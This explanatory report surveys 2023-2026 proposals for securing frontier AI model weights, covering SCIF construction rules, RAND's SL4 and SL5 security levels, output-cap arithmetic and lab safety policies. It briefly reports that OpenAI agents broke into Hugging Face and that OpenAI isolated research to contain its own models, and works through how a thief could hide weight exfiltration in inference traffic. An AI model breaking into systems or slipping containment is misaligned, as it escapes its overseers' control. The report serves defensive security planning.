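# Proposals for government-grade secure data centers for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

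## Frontier data centers and the rules for classified facilities

A government-grade secure data center for frontier AI would hold the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day and protect them about as closely as the United States protects its most secret information. Researchers, think tanks, presidents and Congress have proposed versions of it since 2023. Most of the proposals borrow from rules that US intelligence agencies wrote for rooms where people read and discuss secrets, and much of the disagreement is about how well those rules fit a campus of buildings full of chips.

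### Model weights

Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

The research organization RAND (2024) introduced the scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that later proposals use. Its report singled out weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing, the training data and the refinements to the training method. The report cited training costs, now dated, of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs chips to run the model, which the report put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but this is hard to keep secret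 and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

A company whose model weights leak loses control over the model's use as well as money. When it serves the model over the internet, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot recall the copy. By early 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Because copies cannot be recalled, there is also no point in guarding weights that the developer has already published.

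Frontier model weights took up terabytes in 2024, which would fit on a few ordinary drives. RAND still treated their size as an advantage for defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password. The advantage is greater on slower connections. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second and about three months at one megabit per second.

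A secure building protects weights much better than it protects the know-how for building the next model, which a rival would also want. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, whereas know-how sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation.

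### The scale of current sites

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power (the electrical capacity for computing hardware alone), and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the scale of these sites should be roughly right, but the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

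Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that eighteen buildings are in operation there, at a capital cost of $39.3 billion. The first seven held nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in October 2025. The number of working buildings grew from seven in June 2025 to eleven that December, sixteen by March 2026 and eighteen by October. Fourteen more are due in 2028, probably with a newer generation of chip. Across the industry, Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. So building crews work next to running machines for years, while technicians keep bringing in new hardware and removing failed hardware.

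Many outside companies own, use or supply the equipment at such a site. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Anthropic uses them. At Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI shares chips it owns with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, so one developer's weights can sit on a competitor's hardware. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that US firms regularly buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling parts from Chinese manufacturers, and that power and cooling controllers come from a small set of vendors whose own supply chains are opaque.

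New Carlisle is part of Amazon's Project Rainier. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, described the project as a million chips spread over three states, most of them used for inference, which means answering users rather than training new models. Inference needs a steady flow of data out of the building, and each group of chips that answers users needs the weights in memory. A site that sent out a million words a second would send a terabyte of plain text in roughly two days. A thief who managed to disguise weights as ordinary answers could hide the theft in a small share of that flow for a month or two.

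*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) found that policy had mostly treated AI data centers as ordinary data centers, with no separate work on security requirements for AI.

### SCIFs and ICD 705

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Some intelligence, typically information that could expose a source or collection method, is subject to further controls as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Each compartment has its own list of people allowed to see its contents. Material labeled TS/SCI is both Top Secret and compartmented.

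A sensitive compartmented information (SCI) facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that the government has approved for SCI. Most look ordinary. In *Modernizing the Secure Area*, Fisher (2026), a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes offices, conference rooms and laboratories with unusual locks, heavy doors and no personal phones. Fisher writes that companies run more than ten thousand secure areas of various kinds. The most common is the Defense Department's open storage area, which, by Fisher's account, holds classified material outside the SCI compartments under less demanding rules.

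The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote the governing rule, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 705 or ICD 705. It requires agencies to process, store, use and discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF. Accreditation is a formal decision by a responsible official that the facility meets the standard and may operate. The directive is three pages long, and the detailed requirements are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

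Those specifications start from a complete perimeter: walls, floor, ceiling, doors, windows and every opening for a pipe, cable or duct. The standard wall has three layers of wallboard on closely spaced studs, with sound-deadening fill between them and sealant at the top and bottom to keep speech from carrying. Where people leave classified material out overnight and the surroundings offer no other protection, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood to resist a break-in. The single main entrance has an approved combination lock and an access control device. Alarms cover every perimeter door, and guards must respond within 15 minutes, or within five if classified material is in the open and no outer layer of security surrounds the room. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count as such a layer, which suits a data center campus quite well.

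Other requirements are poorly suited to a frontier data center. Builders must keep duct openings to a minimum, and any opening over 96 square inches, a little less than ten inches square, generally needs bars or a grille. New Carlisle, however, cools its chips directly with air and has a gigawatt of heat to remove. During renovation, barriers must separate construction workers from operations. The design and construction work should go to US companies employing US citizens, or at least permanent residents and others with protected status. The accrediting official must approve the design and a construction security plan before building starts. An existing wall can pass if it is solid enough, but a site built quickly for commercial use will have little of the required paperwork.

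A server hall may need acoustic protection even though people rarely talk there. Lee lists the sound of a processor, the power draw of its fans and its electromagnetic field among the signals from which an attacker can work out what a computer is doing. A planner might otherwise drop the acoustic rules, because the specifications waive them for areas where people lock material away and never discuss it.

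TEMPEST is the government's name for leaks of this kind, chiefly electromagnetic ones, and for the measures against them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the measures as broader than radio shielding, covering conductive enclosures, shielded cables, power-line filters, and rules on where equipment stands. Under the specifications, a certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the plans and decides what the particular site needs. This reviewer is a government employee, according to a briefing by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). Fisher, by contrast, writes as though every finished SCIF were a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps radio signals in. A large plot of controlled land around the building can reduce the need for shielding, because signals weaken with distance. This could matter a great deal for a data center, since shielding 18 buildings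 is a much larger job than shielding a conference room.

The head of an intelligence agency has the power to accredit and may delegate it to one named official. Waivers need a documented mission need and the signature of the agency head or a second official, who must be someone other than the accrediting official. ODNI requires a waiver for exceeding the standard as well as for falling short of it. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, the physical standard that accompanies the directive, every intelligence agency must accept a SCIF that another has accredited without waivers, and extra local requirements would interfere with this reciprocity. The same document tells accrediting officials to reduce risk to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost, which leaves them room for judgment. A company that holds no SCI and has no agency sponsor has no one to ask for accreditation.

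A separate directive, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008), governs a person's eligibility for access to SCI, which depends on a background investigation. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires the particular information. The building rules therefore allow a SCIF to contain compartmented areas, which some of the people who work elsewhere in the SCIF may not enter unescorted. The walls stop outsiders, while vetting is meant to stop a trusted employee who intends to carry something out. A company can build the walls itself, but it cannot grant its staff government clearances.

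The rules are also changing. A January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence required every SCIF to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, and Fisher still gives that date in July 2026. But *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the government withdrew the requirement for the accompanying compliance plans on May 4, 2026, leaving no uniform deadline, and that a revised standard is coming. Meanwhile, version 1.5.1 of the specifications, from 2021, remains in force. The firm, which sells advice on such projects, estimates that planning, construction and accreditation take 12 to 24 months or longer. On Epoch AI's trend, the largest AI site grows by a factor of three to eleven in 12 to 24 months.

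### Standards for unclassified and for classified information

Proposals for AI data centers cite a few federal standards from two separate systems, sometimes as if the standards were levels of a single scale. One system protects sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings for a weapon part, and the other protects classified information. Meeting even the strictest standard in the first system does not permit a company to hold Secret documents.

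| Standard | What it protects | Who decides that a site or system complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Unclassified** | | |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Sensitive unclassified government information on contractors' own computers | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract |
| CMMC Level 3 | The same kind of information, in the Pentagon's most sensitive programs | Defense Department assessors |
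| FedRAMP High | Unclassified federal data in commercial clouds, where a breach would do severe harm | The federal agency that uses the cloud |
| **Classified** | | |
| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems, which include all classified federal systems | The agency responsible for the system |
| Impact Level 6 (IL6) | Information up to Secret in clouds that serve the Defense Department | The Defense Department |
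| ICD 705 | The rooms and buildings that hold SCI | An intelligence agency's accrediting official |

The two systems are easy to confuse because both draw on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP High is a selection of controls from that catalog. CNSSI 1253 explains how to select controls from it for national security systems, and IL6 builds on both documents. A plan can therefore follow NIST SP 800-53 whether or not the site could hold anything classified. IL6 covers information only up to Secret, not TS/SCI. ICD 705 covers construction, alarms and entry, and leaves the security of the computers inside mostly to other rules.

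CNSSI 1253 is also under review. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued in June, re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which is responsible for the instruction. It gave the committee 90 days to review all its existing policies and another 90 to rescind or harmonize those it selects, so the process ends in December 2026. Meanwhile, NIST's standards apply as a minimum unless the committee provides otherwise. The memorandum also refers to commercial cloud companies already accredited to host national security systems. Private firms therefore already run classified computing, but a classified site on the scale of New Carlisle would be new.

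### The legal status of privately owned weights

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs the classification system, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. Weights that a company trained with its own money, for its own purposes, normally meet none of these conditions, however dangerous the model may be. A commercial laboratory's flagship model is therefore ordinarily protected as a trade secret rather than as classified information. However, weights that a company trains on classified data or develops under a classified contract can be classified, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons information on a separate legal basis.

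ICD 705, IL6 and CNSSI 1253 therefore do not automatically apply to frontier data centers. The unclassified standards mostly do not either, because they apply to government information or government customers. American Security Project notes that FedRAMP covers federal systems in commercial clouds, not privately owned infrastructure in general. No federal rule requires clearances or even background checks for people with access to AI data centers.

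A proposal can close that gap in three ways. The government can write the rules into a contract or lease, which binds only companies that want what the government offers. Congress can impose the rules by law. Or a company can adopt them voluntarily. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) envisages voluntary adoption, with a company's own security officer taking the place of the accrediting official. This is the quickest route but gives the least assurance, because the company can relax the rules when they become inconvenient and no outside authority has to inspect the site.

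A plan that promises protection "like a SCIF" therefore leaves most of the practical questions open:

- Which rules for classified facilities would the plan adopt: the construction standard, the TEMPEST review, the vetting of people, or only some of these?
- Which would it change or leave out, and is the reason that they do not suit a data center or that they cost too much?
- Who would own the land, the building and the chips, given that the developer of a model is often a tenant already?
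- Who would accredit the site, and could that person refuse?
- Who would pay? When agencies share a SCIF, ODNI's *ICS 705-2* charges the cost of changes to the tenant that needs them, unless the parties agree otherwise. No comparable default exists for a privately owned AI site whose protection benefits the public as well as its owner.

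## RAND's two highest security levels for model weights

To use RAND's scale, a company decides which attackers it has to keep out, and the matching level describes the protection that experts think this would take. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues first set out the problem of securing model weights in a 2023 interim paper, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported the paper's count of about 40 ways to attack. The full report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, followed in May 2024, and RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) announced it to policymakers.

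### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government national security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The team combined the interviewees' views with academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press coverage.

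The team listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They include guessing passwords, plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. The team included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The evidence is therefore hardest to check for the most advanced attacks, which matter most for SL4 and SL5.

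RAND then defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities, and one security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
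| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Each budget covers one operation and excludes whatever the attacker has already built. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping them takes a similar investment, although an insider has far less money and far more access. SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. The leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop.

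The experts scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each attack against an average technology company, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). For placing a trained agent as a job candidate, every class up to and including crime syndicates scored 1, the SL4 class scored 3 and the SL5 class scored 5. The team generally assigned a defense to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters, then adjusted the lists with the experts. RAND counts eight of the 38 attacks as feasible only for states, though the report's summary says "about a dozen". Even senior security staff may never have encountered some of these attacks.

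For each level, the report lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum and calls the list a benchmark. It warns that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. A company that announces it "complies with SL4" is therefore claiming a status the report does not define. Thiergart and colleagues took the name SL5 from RAND for the standard they drafted in 2026.

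The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a great deal about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The published lists are a compromise between these views. The definitions reflect some of this doubt. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas someone "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts its own.

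### Security level 4

At SL4, a company keeps its weights only in what RAND calls protected setups, which are physically separate from the outside world. A setup can be a single server or an entire data center. If it is a data center, the company's own offices count as outside. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet this requirement, though a more customized one might, and it required any cloud arrangement to give the company's hardware at least its own room. The company must also never give third parties access to the weights or the setup. Read literally, this rule would be hard to meet at a site like New Carlisle, where Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses.

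Hardware limits, such as a low-bandwidth cable, must keep the total data that continuously leaves the setup, across all connections, below a small share of the size of the weights per year. RAND gives 5 percent as an example and says that setting the number properly needs more research. Requests and answers go through special-purpose chips that cannot run arbitrary code and support only simple requests for inference and, if necessary, training. An attacker can do much less with such a chip than with an ordinary server, which can run any code. Monitoring logs leave through one-way links to a separate network with no outside connections, so an intruder cannot go back and edit them.

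Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted even during use. The protected part of the chip generates the key and never releases it, and runs only signed code that auditors have checked in advance. That code only decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the answer. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step. The report qualifies the recommendation with "when available", because in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use on GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and existing versions did not protect against physical attack, a threat that secure buildings are meant to address.

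The supply chain was also a weak point. SL4 requires an audit of the source code behind all the hardware on devices, and RAND named network cards and GPUs as particularly large gaps. Popular machine learning software would probably fail the review too, because it depends on many outside packages. A company would have to work very hard to secure that software or write its own.

Many of the other measures concern people:

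- Guards and digital systems cover every way in, so that no one person, or even two people acting together, can reach the setup without further approval.
- Phones, laptops and USB sticks stay out.
- Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has hijacked several employees' accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight.
- Staff with direct access go through a program modeled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.
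- The company vets its investors, because an investor can also apply pressure.
- The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of capable state hackers, and it can veto product decisions.

The company also maintains four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. Under RAND's definition, each layer should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system. This is because states stockpile zero-days, software flaws that the makers do not yet know about, so the defender has to assume that some layers will fail without warning. Test software inside the setup keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet, to check that the isolation works.

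### Security level 5

SL5 includes everything in SL4 and gives a company two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network, which RAND expected to suit training and research that needs direct access to the weights. Researchers work there in person. Taking anything out, whether a USB stick or a sheet of paper, is rare and requires review and approval by several people, and no more than 50 GB in total may leave each month. Data leaves encrypted, on easily destroyed media that each hold at most 1% of the weights; RAND suggests optical discs. For a 2 TB model, the limit is 20 GB per disc, which allows a DVD but not an ordinary Blu-ray.

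An isolated network cannot serve customers, so RAND proposes a second form of storage for production use. It is based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and uses it on request without ever revealing it. The organizations at the root of the internet's certificate system protect their keys this way. RAND's version would hold the entire model, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than anything else in the report, because no individual or group could access the weights except through a few fixed operations.

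RAND knew of no implementation of such a module and listed problems a designer would have to solve, such as how to copy weights between modules when demand rises, keep many chips synchronized, and stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers. These problems are hard for a frontier model, which runs on many chips that exchange data constantly. The module would have to protect terabytes in continuous use, compared with a few hundred bytes for a module that holds a cryptographic key. If training inside the modules proves infeasible, engineers would train on the isolated network and load the finished weights into modules there. No other storage device could leave with the weights.

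The specification for the module also contains an error. RAND wants its enclosure to conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, has only four levels. The nearest real requirement is Level 4, which calls for an enclosure that detects attempts to get in and erases the secrets inside. A contract that copied RAND's wording would require a certificate that no laboratory can issue. The error is less serious because RAND adds that conforming to the standard may not be enough and that companies should ask the national security agencies for guidance.

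RAND calls for multiple armed guards around the storage at all times. Nobody may work on the system alone, even with full authorization. Staff physically remove or disable cameras, speakers, antennas and USB ports instead of switching them off in software. They also regularly inspect every device on the isolated network, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. These inspections would be reasonable in a single hall but very demanding on a campus. The first seven buildings at New Carlisle held nearly half a million chips. At one minute per chip, a weekly inspection would occupy about 200 people full time, or 400 if they had to work in pairs.

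Supply rules also tighten, so the company must build its own software and hardware or get them from extremely reliable sources. RAND imagines the national security community providing a short list of trusted hardware makers. Engineers prove mathematically that the most critical hardware behaves as designed. If someone loses a key, the data can't be recovered, because any recovery procedure would give attackers another way in. If the system goes down, it stays down until someone can fix it within the rules, which forbid plugging in an outside device to find the fault. Senior officials and everyone who handles sensitive material get physical protection to make them harder to threaten. The number of independent layers doubles again, to eight.

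RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It left out measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, but many of the measures it included, especially the sealed module, still had to be developed. It said that some of the work might take years, without specifying how many, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. It also advised companies in a hurry to start any high-level measures with long lead times while still completing the lower levels. Nevo later addressed the practical side in a construction plan that the Institute for Progress published.

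### What the output caps allow

The caps on outgoing data are the most concrete numbers in the two benchmarks. If a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and each is stored in two bytes, the weights take up 2 TB. The SL4 example cap of 5 percent would then allow 100 GB of outgoing data a year. Spread evenly over the year, this is about 25 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a telephone modem in the mid-1990s. At that rate, copying all the weights would take 20 years.

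The SL5 cap of 50 GB a month allows 600 GB a year, so a full copy takes 40 months. The higher level therefore looks looser, but it is not, because SL5 includes all the SL4 measures. The 5 percent cap still applies to every network connection. It also applies to the sealed modules, which have to stand inside an SL4 setup. The 50 GB limit adds the routes that a slow cable does not cover, such as discs and paper. (RAND words the SL4 cap as a limit on continuous connections, so on a strict reading discs could carry out another 500 GB a year.)

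The SL4 cap is 5 percent of the weights, so it grows with the model, while the SL5 cap is fixed at 600 GB. The two are equal for a 12 TB model, which has six trillion parameters at two bytes each. For larger models, the SL5 cap is stricter.

However, a thief may not need all 2 TB. Engineers often compress models to four bits per parameter with only a modest loss of quality, which would shrink this model to 500 GB. Many frontier models also consist partly of separate "experts", only a few of which process any given word, and RAND thought stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

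| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 GB a year | At 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 2 TB | 20 years | 40 months |
| Four-bit copy | 500 GB | 5 years | 10 months |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 GB | 15 months | 2.5 months |

RAND accounts for this in its advice for SL3. It advises companies to set such limits as if the weights were four-bit, and then to add a large buffer by assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. The 2 TB model would then count as 200 GB, and a limit of 5 percent a year would be 10 GB, or about 2.5 kilobits per second. A company that applies the 5 percent to the full file size would allow a thief to take ten times as much.

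These limits would severely restrict a commercial service. At 25 kilobits per second, a setup can send out about 500 words of plain text a second. A site that sends a million words a second would use up its yearly allowance in less than five hours. Compressing the text would help only by a small factor, far less than needed. RAND appears to set the cap for each setup, so a company could run many small ones, but that would raise the total outflow, and a thief who controlled 20 of them could collect a full copy of the weights in a year. A cap of this size suits a research cluster or a model for a small group of users, but not a product with millions of customers.

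RAND's experts argued heatedly about output caps. Some thought they were an incredibly useful defense that would barely hinder legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would do severe harm. Judging by the arithmetic, who is right seems to depend mostly on what the model is for. The numbers are rough, though. Elsewhere in the SL3 advice, RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each of perhaps 50 researchers, which adds up to 50 GB a month, the whole SL5 allowance. In the same passage it suggests a limit of 1 percent of the weights per year, or 20 GB for the 2 TB model.

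### How much comes from the rules for classified facilities

RAND ties each of the upper levels to existing federal requirements. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and was to add those in CMMC Level 3 once the Pentagon had finished them. SL4 requires controls comparable to FedRAMP High, but not the certification itself. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI. The first three standards cover unclassified information, so the scale goes directly from unclassified standards to TS/SCI, without a level based on the rules for Secret information, such as IL6. A company that reached SL4 by meeting these standards would have little experience with classified facilities when it started on SL5.

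SL4 also does not require a SCIF. The weights need protection against eavesdropping and only "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". In practice, this means keeping the machines away from untrusted devices in the same room, out of sight of windows, and away from thin walls with untrusted spaces behind them. A commercial data center could take these precautions without rebuilding, but they probably would not stop a well-equipped team from picking up emanations at a distance. RAND's experts differed sharply on how feasible such attacks are, so it is hard to say how much security SL4 loses by not requiring stronger protection.

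For SL5, the RAND report refers companies to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's technical specifications for SCIFs and to the relevant government bodies for the rest, but it does not require government accreditation. A company would therefore not need an agency sponsor, but there would also be no official who could refuse accreditation. Unless an agency agreed to help, the company would have to conduct the TEMPEST review and vet staff, which the government does for an accredited SCIF.

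RAND wrote its measures for AI developers, put government action outside the report's scope, and left ownership and payment mostly to the company. It says that an SL4 company spends a "nonnegligible" part of its annual budget on information security. The company's security staff inspect the site, as do outside teams that the company hires to attack it. These outside teams can find real weaknesses, but they report to the company. At SL4, they must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

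### What the laboratories say about their own levels

Most leading developers have published a safety policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 that cover the security of model weights. Not all of the companies use RAND's scale, and those that do tend to attach conditions.

Anthropic has moved away from a commitment to SL4. Its earlier policy required it to meet that level, which it called the ASL-4 security standard, once its models became capable enough. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the February 2026 rewrite turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it bore the costs of SL4 while competitors did not. Williams and Freund note that the old commitment already had an escape clause for that situation. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers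 SL5 not currently possible, which was RAND's view two years earlier.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps this arrangement. The company commits to maintaining its existing protections, called ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for two kinds of model: those that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate the work of top research teams. For the research models, the attackers it considers include teams backed by top-tier states. On RAND's definitions, defending against a top-priority theft attempt by such a state requires SL5, so even the recommendation may be one level too low. Anthropic also plans ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Their goal resembles SL5, but the company does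 not promise to reach that level.

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its policy in February 2025. In April 2026 it raised the level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, describes this level as RAND's SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND assigns roughly these attackers to SL3, so the name may slightly understate the target. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company proceed below the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer did this, the least careful one could set the level for all of them.

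OpenAI describes particular controls instead. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development, not only at release, once a model reaches the threshold it calls Critical. In August 2026 the company found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity, a few weeks after OpenAI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company responded by isolating risky research work from the internet, so that a single breach should not open a path out, and kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met the new requirements. It reported great cost and delays to its research.

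OpenAI built these barriers mainly to contain its own models, whereas RAND's measures are meant to prevent theft. The two purposes overlap, since a model without internet access cannot easily send its weights out. But this isolation would not stop a bribed technician, and it does not include the guards, shielding or vetted hardware of RAND's upper levels.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale from model weights to know-how, with 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five levels. They judged that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels.

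## Calls for a government-guarded AI project, 2024 to 2025

RAND left companies responsible for protecting model weights, though it expected them to need government help at the highest security level. Over the following year, three documents discussed a national program in which the government would protect the development of the most capable models and, to some degree, direct it. All three refer to the Manhattan Project, the secret US effort that built the first atomic bombs. The program would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

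### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo at OpenAI criticizing the company's security, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking information. In June 2024, a month after RAND's report, he published the online essay *Situational Awareness*, which Fortune (2025) describes as a 165-page monograph. Its security chapter distinguishes model weights from "algorithmic secrets", the know-how for building better models. Aschenbrenner thought protecting the know-how was more urgent, because the laboratories were already working out the key methods, while the weights most worth stealing were still years away. He guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and watch closely.

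He called RAND's report the best public guide to protecting weights and gave his own sketch of what would keep out a determined state:

- Data centers would have no outside network connection and would be guarded like the most secure military bases, with fortifications and a response team on site.
- All researchers would work in a SCIF, hold clearances, and accept constant monitoring, integrity tests and less freedom to leave their jobs.
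- Each person would know only their own part of the work, and running any code would take approval from several people.
- The computers would meet the general requirements for TS/SCI networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep trying to break in.

Aschenbrenner wanted the same protection for the data centers that run finished models, which would prevent them from serving customers over the internet. RAND addressed that problem with the sealed module, while Aschenbrenner mostly postponed it. He expected companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built bombers before it built the 707 airliner.

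Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement rests partly on an estimate from an unnamed security expert. The expert thought that even if a private company made an all-out effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. This is one person's judgment, and it is fairly optimistic about government, since some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder such an operation. Aschenbrenner's other argument is easier to check. Only the state can imprison people for leaking national secrets or run the clearance system, and it has long experience dealing with foreign intelligence services.

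In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that a government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He does not think this requires nationalization. The companies might work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers. He adds that such an arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

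Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation, although he called the project "the only sane one" of the available options. He did not settle the legal arrangements, which matter for his security plan because a classified contract could bring the weights under the classification rules, while a loose joint venture might not.

### The Commission's recommendation

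Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security consequences of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

Under the recommendation, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and give the executive branch broad authority to sign them. The defense secretary would also give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority under the federal system that ranks defense orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial orders, so a rated project could get scarce items such as transformers sooner.

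Neither action concerns security. The Commission borrowed the Manhattan Project's urgency and its use of contractors, but the recommendation doesn't mention guarded sites, clearances or secrecy. Congress could carry it out in full without making the weights any more secure. Tong also noted the lack of a specific investment strategy in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

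Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". When asked about the danger of losing control of such systems, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government.

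The target is also unclear. The Commission defines AGI as AI that is as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, then adds that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A program could reach the first threshold well before the second.

### Gladstone AI's investigation

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. These included special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives from leading laboratories, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers, export control experts and executives of companies that build data centers. In November 2024 they toured a working AI data center with former special forces and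 intelligence personnel, who looked for ways to attack it.

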